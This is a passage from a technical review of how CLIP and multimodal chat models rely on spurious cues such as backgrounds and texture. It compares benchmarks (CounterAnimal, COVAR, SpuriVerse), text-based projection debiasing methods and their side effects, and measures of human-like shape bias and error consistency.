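In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) attributed even less of the gap to backgrounds. Their method groups similar image patches, blocks the class token from using each group in turn, and measures how much the image's similarity to a label falls. It treats the groups that cause the largest drops as supporting the label. An error counts as background-driven if the groups supporting the wrong label overlap more with the background than with the objects.

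A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. The shares attributed to the background were 6.2% and 7.3%, which appear to be shares of the errors, not of all photographs. If so, background-driven errors affected 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar mistaken for a cheetah.

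This method misses some effects of the background. Suppose a polar bear's body gives a cosine of 0.25 with "polar bear" and 0.26 with "brown bear", and snow adds 0.03 to the first. The model then classifies the bear correctly on snow (0.28 to 0.26) but as a brown bear on grass (0.25 to 0.26). The method would not count this error as background-driven, because the evidence for "brown bear" comes from the animal, even though the missing snow changed the answer. Removing the background from both groups also removes any help it gives the correct answer, which may be why Rubinstein and colleagues found a larger effect.

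Agarwal and colleagues also changed backgrounds directly. For their benchmark, COVAR, they took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, including a living room, a desert and a railway track. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels, birds that live along streams.

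Of the model's errors on the edited pictures, 15.6% were background-driven. The model was wrong on 47.8% of these pictures, so the background led it to a wrong answer in about 7.5% of them. Much of the remaining loss could have occurred because the pictures no longer had a helpful background. The editing may also have altered some objects or made the pictures look unnatural, so the 23.8-point loss doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds alone.

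Pictures with railway tracks often led CLIP to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever the object was. When the researchers shrank the objects, the model's accuracy fell to 25.0% and the share of background-driven errors rose to 33.9%. The share was similar even for the much larger ViT-bigG/14, at 32.7%.

A CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified only 17.6% of the background section of ImageNet-D, which contains generated images of objects against unusual backgrounds. Accuracy rose to 60.4% when Rubinstein and colleagues greyed out everything except the object, again without using the correct label.

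CLIP therefore relies on backgrounds, but less than its loss of accuracy on CounterAnimal suggests. Neither the masking experiment on CounterAnimal nor COVAR included supervised classifiers, so they do not show which kind of model relies on backgrounds more.

### Does contrastive training itself help?

Wang, Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that contrastive training does not protect a model from spurious cues. They start from Xue and colleagues' simplified setting, in which $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the animal's appearance, but let the strength of the background signal vary. This signal has mean $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, so a larger $\mu$ represents a more prominent background.

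If the background almost always matches the class during training and varies little in appearance, the accuracy on pictures with a mismatched background is at most about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu}{\sigma(1+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem applies when $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma^2+2)/2$. The fraction is then zero or negative, and accuracy is no better than guessing.

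With $\sigma = 1$, this condition requires $\mu$ to be at least 1.5. Accuracy on mismatched pictures is then at most 50%, and at most 31% for $\mu = 2$. For $\mu = 1$, the formula gives 69%, which matches Xue and colleagues' analysis. The two theories are consistent because Xue and colleagues assumed a background signal about as strong as the animal's, while Wang, Lin and colleagues assumed a stronger one. Wang, Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that a contrastive model can fail badly, but it does not compare that model with a supervised one.

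The researchers compared CLIP's contrastive loss with ordinary classifier training by training OpenAI's ViT-B/16 further with each method on pictures of nine kinds of object. Each class had its own background colour in 80% of the training images. In the test images, each object had a background colour associated with another class.

| Training on the coloured pictures | Usual colours (%) | Other classes' colours (%) |
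|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Contrastive, captions name the object | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| Contrastive, captions name object and colour | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 94.8 | 1.3 |

The model learned to rely on colour under both contrastive and supervised training. Captions that mentioned the colour did not help, although such details play an important role in Xue and colleagues' theory. In a separate experiment with coloured digits, the researchers replaced the text encoder with an exact code for each digit and colour. The two kinds of training again gave similar results, so a weak text encoder was not the cause.

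Zero-shot CLIP, which had not been trained on the skewed pictures, lost only 2 points. This suggests that CLIP's advantage on such tests comes largely from pretraining on more varied data, and that further training on a narrow dataset can eliminate that advantage.

### Text labels and trained classifiers

A classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings can learn new shortcuts even if the encoder is unchanged, as happened on CelebA. To compare such classifiers with written labels, Dreyer and colleagues first looked for CLIP's mistakes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each embedding as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Many of these components correspond to recognisable visual themes.

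For each component, they estimated its contribution $R$ to the similarity between an image and a label:

$$R = a\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the component's strength in the image and $y$ is the cosine between image and label. The product estimates how much the cosine would fall if the component were absent. They then looked for images that CLIP confidently matched with the label of a class they didn't belong to, and in which a component contributed far more than it normally does for that class. A common threshold is three standard deviations above its average contribution.

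The researchers inspected these cases and found more than 220 failures. The causes were spurious visual cues, visible text, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

They then tested how well each method ranked true images of a class above the misleading ones. Written labels did better than trained linear classifiers against spurious visual cues but worse against visible text and ambiguous words such as "crane". This is plausible, because a linear classifier learns only from labelled pictures and never processes the word itself. Putting the label into a sentence such as "an image of a crane" helped more with visible text than with ambiguous words.

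The choice of test images affects this comparison. The researchers found many of the images through mistakes made using written labels, which puts written labels at a disadvantage. But for spurious visual cues, they also included 50 known artefacts of the ImageNet dataset, which are more likely to mislead a classifier trained on ImageNet.

Dreyer and colleagues found a background shortcut in a linear classifier they had trained on WhyLesionCLIP embeddings to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. Two of its most influential components responded to red or pink backgrounds, which the classifier treated as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

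To reduce this reliance, the researchers trained another classifier after adding random amounts of the "red" component to the embeddings. Redness was then a poor predictor of the diagnosis, and making the pictures redder lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only 5 points. They did not test written labels on this task, so it is unclear whether using them would have avoided the problem.

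### Shortcuts in chat models

Chat models also recognise animals less reliably on unusual backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a list of 20 similar classes for each CounterAnimal photograph, and its accuracy fell from 40.1% on the easy photographs to 30.1% on the hard ones. Most CLIP models lost more than 10 points, but LLaVA is not clearly more robust, because it lost a quarter of its accuracy on the easy photographs, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost less than a fifth.

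Two benchmarks test chat models on a wider range of cues. In MM-SpuBench (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a model chooses which of four features is best for identifying an object in a picture. One is a real feature of the object, and the other three are spurious. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that this choice may not reflect how the model recognises the object, because a model might choose a spurious feature but still identify the object by its shape.

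Yang, Lee and colleagues therefore looked for wrong answers to ordinary questions about pictures. For example, a model might answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible. They began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of them incorrectly, then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by a spurious cue. Human reviewers accepted 194 of the flagged errors.

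To check the remaining cases, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it for each question. They kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three chat models by 30 points or more. The final benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains 124 spurious correlations, each with one original picture and the ten generated pictures that include the cue. Backgrounds are only one of its six categories. The two largest are a distracting object that dominates the picture (37%) and objects that usually appear together (33%).

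| Model | Original pictures (%) | Generated pictures with the cue (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 chat models scored below chance on the original pictures, and the best reached 37.9%. This is partly because the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4o got wrong, which especially affected GPT-4o's own score. But the other models also tended to choose wrong answers, so many of them share GPT-4o's weaknesses. The scores do not measure how common such shortcuts are, since the 124 questions make up only about 1% of GPT-4o's original errors. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

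Asking the models to reason step by step helped little on the original pictures. GPT-4o improved from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still close to guessing, when the prompt told it to first describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them.

Further training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on generated pictures with misleading cues and tested it on correlations that were not in the training set. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced both the gain and the loss: accuracy was 64.8% on the original pictures and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

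Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions and did worse without them. Another possibility is that it learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because a prominent cue in the training pictures always pointed to a wrong option. In everyday pictures, though, someone holding an umbrella usually means rain.

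## Can a written description remove a spurious cue from the embedding?

A written description can often weaken a spurious cue without retraining CLIP, but a person or a language model has to think of the cue first. On Waterbirds, the best text-only method raised the worst-group accuracy of a ViT-L/14 from 36% to 84%. However, results for the same method can differ by more than 20 points between papers, and removing a cue can damage other information.

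### Subtracting a direction

CLIP's text encoder can embed descriptions of backgrounds as well as the names of birds. If the embedding of "a photo with a water background" points in the direction that image embeddings move when water appears in a picture, it identifies a *spurious direction*, which simple algebra can remove. An ordinary supervised classifier has no text encoder, so written descriptions can't be used to find its spurious directions.

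Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, first checked whether CLIP's label embeddings already reflect the background. The "landbird" label had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with land backgrounds and 0.66 with water backgrounds, while the "waterbird" label had similarities of 0.65 and 0.70. Each label is closer to its usual background, so the scenery in a picture affects the scores even though the label doesn't mention it.

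The researchers remove the background from a label embedding $t$ by multiplying it by a projection matrix:

$$P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

Each column of $A$ is the embedding of one description of the cue, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $P_0t$ is the part of the label perpendicular to all the descriptions. For a single description whose embedding $a$ has length 1, $P_0t = t-(a\cdot t)\,a$.

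In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number represents the type of bird (positive for waterbirds) and the second represents the background (positive for water). The label "waterbird" is (0.6, 0.8), "landbird" is (−0.6, −0.8), and a picture of a waterbird on land is (0.5, −0.7). The picture scores 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.26 for "waterbird" and 0.26 for "landbird", so the model wrongly labels it a landbird.

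If the description of the background yields the direction (0, 1), projection turns the labels into (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0). The scores become 0.30 and −0.30, and the answer is right. If the description instead yields (0.6, 0.8), which is also the direction of the label "waterbird", projection reduces both labels to (0, 0), so every picture scores zero for both classes.

Real descriptions probably fall between these extremes. With the direction (0.28, 0.96), the label "waterbird" becomes about (0.34, −0.10). The waterbird on land scores 0.24 and is classified correctly, but a waterbird on water at (0.5, 0.7) scores only 0.10. Projection has removed almost half of the label's information about the bird and left the background with a small effect in the opposite direction.

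Projecting the labels rather than the pictures makes little difference, and matters much less than the accuracy of the direction being removed. The projection matrix $P_0$ is symmetric, so $v\cdot(P_0t)=(P_0v)\cdot t$, and the scores differ only if the model rescales the vectors afterwards.

### Calibrating the projection

Chuang and colleagues described the Waterbirds backgrounds in eight sentences, which mentioned places such as forests, oceans and ports. With a ResNet-50, plain projection raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 48.1% but lowered it on CelebA from 75.9% to 61.4%.

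The researchers therefore added a *calibration* step. They wrote pairs of sentences that name the same class but different cues, such as "a landbird with land background" and "a landbird with water background". After a good projection, the two sentences should have nearly the same embedding. The calibrated matrix $Q$ minimises

$$\lVert Q-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert Q\,d_k\rVert^2$$

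where $d_k$ is the difference between the embeddings of the two sentences in pair $k$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The first term keeps $Q$ close to the plain projection, and the second pulls the members of each pair together. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the pairs. The solution has an exact formula, so the method needs neither pictures nor training:

$$Q=P_0M^{-1},\qquad M=I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}d_k d_k^{\top}$$

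The *singular vectors* of the differences $d_k$ are the main directions in which a sentence's embedding moves when only the cue changes, and the singular value $\sigma$ measures how large the movement is. Calibration multiplies the part of a label's embedding along each singular vector by $1/(1+\lambda\sigma^2/n)$. If $\lambda\sigma^2/n$ is 9, a tenth of that part remains. The label's embedding stays almost unchanged along directions in which the cue barely moves the sentences.

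With calibration, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 74.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA. The gains for ViT-L/14 were smaller, from 45.3% to 68.8% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 76.1% on CelebA. Chuang and colleagues also tried pairs that named the cue without the class. With these, the ResNet-50 scored 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA, the latter far below its original accuracy. A phrase such as "with water background" may shift an embedding differently depending on the rest of the sentence.

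The same idea works for image generators that use CLIP's text encoder. Chuang and colleagues calibrated Stable Diffusion with pairs such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" for 80 professions, then generated pictures of 20 other professions. They left out the plain projection because they wanted to balance the sexes rather than erase the distinction between them. They measured imbalance as the distance between the mix of people in the pictures and an even mix. Based on human annotators' labels, the imbalance by sex fell from 0.47 to 0.37 after calibration. The method still failed for some professions. For example, the pictures of carpenters still showed only men.

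### Letting a language model name the cue

Someone who knows Waterbirds can easily describe its backgrounds, but the user of a new classifier may not know which cues to expect. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboShot, a method that uses a language model to suggest them. For example, RoboShot asks the model, "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" If the answer is "water background" and "land background", it computes the difference between the embeddings of the two phrases and removes that direction from every image embedding.

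RoboShot also prompts the language model for the true differences between the classes and strengthens the matching directions. For a unit vector $u$ along such a direction, the image embedding $x$ becomes $x+(x\cdot u)\,u$, which doubles its component along $u$. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, removing spurious directions alone raised worst-group accuracy from 27.3% to 35.8%, and strengthening the true ones alone raised it to 29.8%. Both steps together raised it to 45.2%, but average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.9%.

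The method can also lower accuracy, as it did with ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP. On Waterbirds, ALIGN's worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0%, and its average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, which is close to guessing. The results also depend on the choice of language model. Suggestions from ChatGPT raised a ViT-B/32's score from 27.9% to 54.4%, while those from Flan-T5, a smaller language model, raised it to 32.4%.

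A simpler use of the same knowledge is to name the cue in the labels, as in "waterbird with land background", but this does not reliably cancel the cue's effect. In typographic attacks, labels that mentioned the written word restored many correct answers. On Waterbirds, however, Adila and colleagues found that naming the background raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/32 to 43.5% but lowered that of ViT-L/14 from 27.3% to 10.4%.

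Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, also use a language model to name the cues, but they train the projection instead of calculating it from a formula. The language model writes scene descriptions for every combination of class and suspected cue. For two descriptions with projected embeddings $z$ and $z'$, the loss is

$$\begin{cases}1-z\cdot z' & \text{same class, different cue}\\ \max(0,\ z\cdot z'-m) & \text{different class, same cue}\end{cases}$$

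The first case pulls together a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. The second pushes apart a waterbird and a landbird in the same scenery until their similarity is below the margin $m$. This protects against the failure in the two-dimensional example, where projection erased the difference between the labels.

PRISM applies the trained projection to both labels and pictures. It raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 36.4% to 84.2% and its average accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6%. PRISM-mini, a version that needs less compute, uses Chuang and colleagues' plain projection with cues suggested by the language model, and scored 69.5% on the worst group. Whether one projects the labels or the pictures makes little difference, so the suggested cues probably account for much of PRISM-mini's advantage over the original plain projection.

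The size of that advantage is unclear. Molahasani and colleagues list 45.3% for the original projection with ViT-L/14, while Chuang and colleagues' own table gives 61.4%. The figures in that table are identical to those for the ResNet-50 on CelebA, so they may be a copying error.

Training the projection on text can work for pictures because the text encoder has a similar shortcut. Molahasani and colleagues had CLIP classify written descriptions of scenes with different bird species as "waterbird" or "landbird". The descriptions named the bird, but CLIP's accuracy was only 33.1% in the worst group, compared with 96.0% on average.

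PRISM's results depend even more on the choice of language model than RoboShot's do. On CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 had a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% without PRISM. PRISM raised this to 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o but lowered it to 58.9% with descriptions from a Llama model.

### Shifting the picture instead of projecting it

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, object that projection distorts the distribution of image embeddings. Their method, TIE, moves all pictures with the same background by the same amount. If $v_a$ is the embedding of a description of background $a$, scaled to length 1, each image embedding $h$ with that background becomes

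$$h-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\text{average of } h\cdot v_a \text{ over images with background } a$$

Projection would subtract each picture's own value of $h\cdot v_a$. Subtracting the average leaves the differences between pictures with the same background intact.

This makes TIE more tolerant of a poor description. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the description of a land background points in the same direction as the label "landbird", (−0.6, −0.8). Projection along this direction erased both labels. The waterbird on land, at (0.5, −0.7), has a component of 0.26 in this direction, and a landbird on land, at (−0.5, −0.7), has a component of 0.86. If both birds are equally common, the average is 0.56. After the shift, the waterbird scores 0.30 for "waterbird" and the landbird scores −0.30, so both are classified correctly.

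The example also reveals a weakness, since the size of the shift depends on which pictures the user has. In the Waterbirds training set, 98% of the birds on land are landbirds. An average over such pictures would be 0.85, and the landbird's score for "waterbird" would be −0.01, barely on the correct side.

A theoretical comparison by Lu and colleagues supports this. RoboShot has the higher worst-group accuracy only when the description captures the spurious direction almost perfectly, and its accuracy falls quickly as the description gets worse.

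TIE requires the true background label of every picture, including those it classifies. A second version, TIE*, instead uses CLIP to predict the background by comparing the picture with the descriptions, but it can be less accurate. In a comparison by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, TIE raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from 35.4% to 53.0%, while TIE* left it at 34.1%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' own method, DAT, uses pictures as well as descriptions. For each combination of bird and background, it collects reference pictures and measures how isolated a new picture is from them ($D$). It then divides the picture's score for that combination by $D^{\lambda}$. For Waterbirds, $\lambda$ is 10, so a picture with $D=1.1$ has its score divided by about 2.6.

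Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call DAT zero-shot because it does not change CLIP's weights. But for Waterbirds it needs 56 reference pictures per group, which includes every picture of a waterbird on land in the training set.

FairerCLIP, the method that Dehdashtian and colleagues used to train new mappings for both kinds of embedding, also learns from pictures. It maximises

$$D(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I D(Z_I,S)+D(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T D(Z_T,S)+\tau_z D(Z_I,Z_T)$$

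Here $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ are the new image and text embeddings, $Y$ is the class and $S$ is the cue. $D$ measures statistical dependence, including kinds that no single direction captures. The last term keeps the image and text embeddings comparable, and the weights $\tau$ set the balance between the goals.

When trained without human labels, FairerCLIP updates CLIP's class predictions during training but keeps the original cue predictions, because the new embeddings contain less and less information about the cue. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, updating the class predictions raised worst-group accuracy from 81.1% to 86.1%. Dehdashtian and colleagues still used true cue labels on a validation set to choose the settings.

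### Comparing the methods

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. The last column comes from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' comparison, in which unmodified CLIP scored 31.9%. SAGE, which picks a sentence template for each picture, is the only method listed that uses no information about the cue.

| Method | What it needs to know about the cue | What it alters | Original paper: before / after (%) | Common comparison: after (%) |
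|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | descriptions | labels | 45.3 / 68.8 | 58.9 |
| RoboShot | a language model's suggestions | images | 27.3 / 45.2 | 45.2 |
| TIE | descriptions, true background of each picture | images | – | 78.8 |
| TIE* | descriptions | images | – | 61.6 |
| FairerCLIP | descriptions, training pictures, cue labels for validation | labels and images | 45.3 / 78.1 | – |
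| PRISM-mini | a language model's suggestions | labels and images | 36.4 / 69.5 | – |
| PRISM | a language model's suggestions | labels and images | 36.4 / 84.2 | – |
| SAGE | nothing | sentence template | 27.6 / 47.8 | – |
| DAT | descriptions, reference pictures from each group | scores | – | 83.3 |
| DAT* | descriptions, reference pictures sorted by CLIP | scores | – | 79.8 |

The unmodified encoder scored from 27% to 45%, so the final accuracies are not directly comparable. Results for the same method also vary. In their paper on SAGE, Ye and colleagues tested TIE* with the same encoder and measured a worst-group accuracy of 39.1%, more than 22 points below the figure in the table. For RoboShot they measured 48.1%, close to the original result.

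The figures don't show how much of each gain comes from removing the background. Much of one ViT-L/14's error on Waterbirds came from a general bias toward "landbird", which also affected waterbirds on water. Changing the labels or shifting the image embeddings can correct such a bias even if the background still has just as much influence. Accuracy for all four groups would help separate the two effects, but most of these papers report only worst-group and average accuracy.

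The gains on CelebA are smaller. Unmodified CLIP started from a much higher worst-group accuracy there than on Waterbirds, which left less to correct. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' comparison, the methods in the last column of the table raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.4% to between 77.7% and 84.9%.

### Editing parts of the encoder

Researchers can also look for the parts of the encoder that supply the cue, rather than changing the final embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues had matched attention heads with written descriptions, and for some heads these were mostly about places. Removing those heads' contributions improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The method again relies on text, but here a person reads the descriptions and decides which heads to remove.

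*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents Locate-Then-Correct, a method that automatically finds the attention heads in a vision transformer associated with spurious cues and switches them off, much as Dyslexify does for written words. The method also identifies heads that carry information relevant to the task.

Removing a head is a coarser edit than removing a direction. Because one head can respond to many places, removing it doesn't require a separate description of each, but it also removes everything else the head contributes. Dyslexify's effect on reading shows how much those other contributions can matter.

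Sparse autoencoders offer smaller units, such as the "red" component that Dreyer and colleagues varied in a medical version of CLIP. They can also be used to construct a direction for projection. One way is to average each component's strength over pictures with a concept and over pictures without it, take the difference between the two averages, and convert the result back into an ordinary embedding. A stricter version ignores components that are active in both sets of pictures, on the assumption that they represent context.

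Singular vectors can also supply directions without an autoencoder. One method subtracts the embeddings of pictures without a concept from those of pictures with it, then takes the leading singular vector of the differences. This resembles Chuang and colleagues' calibration but uses pictures instead of sentences.

### Side effects

A method can raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and still damage information that Waterbirds does not test. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) measures such side effects. It compares ways of finding a direction $v$ for a concept and removes that direction from an image embedding $h$ by projection, $h-(v\cdot h)\,v$. The directions came from up to 500 pictures with the concept and 500 without it, so the results apply only indirectly to directions found from text.

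The benchmark covers CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original embeddings and checked how its accuracy changed when they edited the embeddings. They measured two kinds of side effect:

- *Collateral damage* is a change in accuracy on pictures that lack the concept. For example, removing "water background" should not affect the classification of birds on land.
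- *Cross-concept robustness* is how well a concept remains detectable after the removal of another one, such as hair colour after the removal of sex.

A linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two sets of pictures, best separated pictures with a concept from those without it. Its directions also overlapped least with those of other concepts. But removing them had harmful side effects, often worse than those of removing directions found with sparse autoencoders. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that a direction's accuracy in detecting a concept poorly predicts the side effects of removing it.

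In a separate test, the researchers added the concept to pictures, giving them each picture with and without it. Perfectly removing the concept from the embedding would return accuracy to its level on the unaltered pictures. Some methods achieved this, but others, including standard baselines and more elaborate methods based on optimisation, did not. A single projection may not undo the effect of an addition on the embedding, even when people know exactly what they added.

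Projection based on text also has side effects. Dehdashtian and colleagues measured how unevenly the sexes appeared among the faces that CLIP matched to descriptions such as "a friendly person". For ViT-L/14, plain projection, which should have removed the "male" and "female" directions, raised this skew from 0.21 to 0.35, while the calibrated version left it almost unchanged at 0.20. The same calibration lowered the skew by race from 0.77 to 0.46, so a method that works for one attribute may not work for another.

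Some attributes also carry real information about the class. Dehdashtian and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise high cheekbones, which they describe as more common in men. Among people with high cheekbones, an ordinary linear classifier on ViT-L/14 embeddings was 14 points more accurate for one sex than for the other. FairerCLIP, trained with labels, almost eliminated this difference and reduced overall accuracy only from 84.8% to 83.8%. The overall loss can therefore be small even when the attribute and the class are related, at least when labelled pictures are available.

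### Cues that nobody named

Yang and colleagues point out that spurious correlations are often specific to a field, and that developers cannot anticipate all of them when they train a general model. In one collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear with benign lesions. Models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays have relied on hospital-specific markers. If a doctor asks a language model about the visible differences between two diagnoses, the answer may not include either cue.

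Results for medical images are mixed. Adila and colleagues found that RoboShot raised the worst-group accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, from 28.9% to 41.6% on chest X-rays. On a different set of chest X-rays, from COVID-19 research, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 32.8%. The second result may be based on very few images, since 13 correct answers out of 29 would give 44.8%.

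Even if someone thinks of the cue, a written description can remove it only if the text encoder represents it. A faint artefact of a particular scanner may never appear in a caption. In that case, no sentence's embedding would point in the artefact's direction, although the image encoder could still pick up the artefact.

SAGE does not require anyone to name the cue. Ye and colleagues tested it on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources that differ in many ways at once. Averaged over five encoders, worst-group accuracy rose from 23.0% to 33.8%, compared with 30.1% for RoboShot and 31.7% for TIE*. On Waterbirds, the average rose from 36.7% with unmodified CLIP to 44.9% with SAGE. SAGE helps somewhat, but it can only choose among existing templates, all of which may be sensitive to the same background.

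Another option is to search a model's components for the cue first and name it afterwards, as Dreyer and colleagues did with redness in skin photographs. This search needs pictures in which the cue misleads the model, and a person still has to judge whether the feature is spurious or a real sign of the disease.

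## Does training on captions make vision more like human vision?

In some respects it does. When an image combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, CLIP's vision transformers classify it by shape much more often than an older ImageNet classifier does, though less often than people do. In a 2021 comparison of 52 models, CLIP's errors matched people's, image by image, better than any other model's did. Captions explain only part of this, because the design of the image encoder matters too, and some models trained without captions also rely more on shape than texture. Relying on shape doesn't protect a model from misleading backgrounds or written words.

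### A cat with elephant skin

Surface texture can be a spurious cue. Wrinkled grey skin usually belongs to an elephant, but a model that relies on it might also call a crumpled grey blanket an elephant. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and others published the *cue-conflict test*, which uses images in which texture and shape conflict. A style-transfer program redraws one picture with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. A person or model sorts 1,280 of these images into 16 categories.

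*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}}$$

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report a shape bias of 96% for people, 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and about 60% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Most of the multimodal chat models they tested scored between 53% and 74% when choosing from a list of categories.

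The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, but the underlying counts include them. The counts cover 1,200 images, since researchers leave out the 80 in which both cues come from the same category. The ResNet-50 chose the shape for about 180 images, the texture for 628 and something else for 392. CLIP chose the shape for about 615, the texture for 394 and something else for 191. CLIP gave more than three times as many shape answers as the ResNet-50, but it still chose the texture for about a third of the images.

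### Errors on the same images

Two observers can be equally accurate and still find different images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with *error consistency*, which is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong answers:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}},\qquad c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected if their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent.

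If two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they err on entirely different images, they agree only on the 60 that both get right, and $\kappa$ is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32 = −0.25. If half of each observer's errors fall on the same images, they agree on 80 images and $\kappa$ is 0.375. If all their errors coincide, $\kappa$ is 1. Even then they may be using different strategies, because $\kappa$ doesn't measure which wrong answers they gave or why.

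*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest comparison of this kind. The researchers recorded 85,120 trials with 90 participants, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among the same 16 categories. The 17 datasets included sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs altered with noise, blur, rotation or low contrast. The researchers then tested 52 models on these images.

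The gap in robustness was closing, and the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the datasets. The researchers showed people each image only briefly, to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, so people might have done better with more time. The table shows five of the models. All except CLIP learned to predict class labels, although another model generated some of the labels for Noisy Student.

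| Model | Training images (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | 14 | 67.2 | 0.252 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 | 69.8 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 | 82.9 | 0.169 |

CLIP had the highest error consistency with humans of all 52 models and the third-highest accuracy. Noisy Student was the most accurate, but its errors were less human-like than the ResNet-50's. All the models, including CLIP, agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

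The average combines very different results across datasets. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On sketches, CLIP agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. On the other 12 datasets, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

### Captions, data or architecture?

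CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet classifier in its training data, its loss function and usually its architecture, so comparing the two cannot show what captions contribute. Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Noisy Student's low error consistency suggests that a large dataset is not enough. To test whether CLIP had learned from better labels, they had CLIP relabel the ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this hardly improved its results. The contrastive loss was not enough either, because a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder did poorly on most of the distorted images. They concluded that the loss and the architecture work together.

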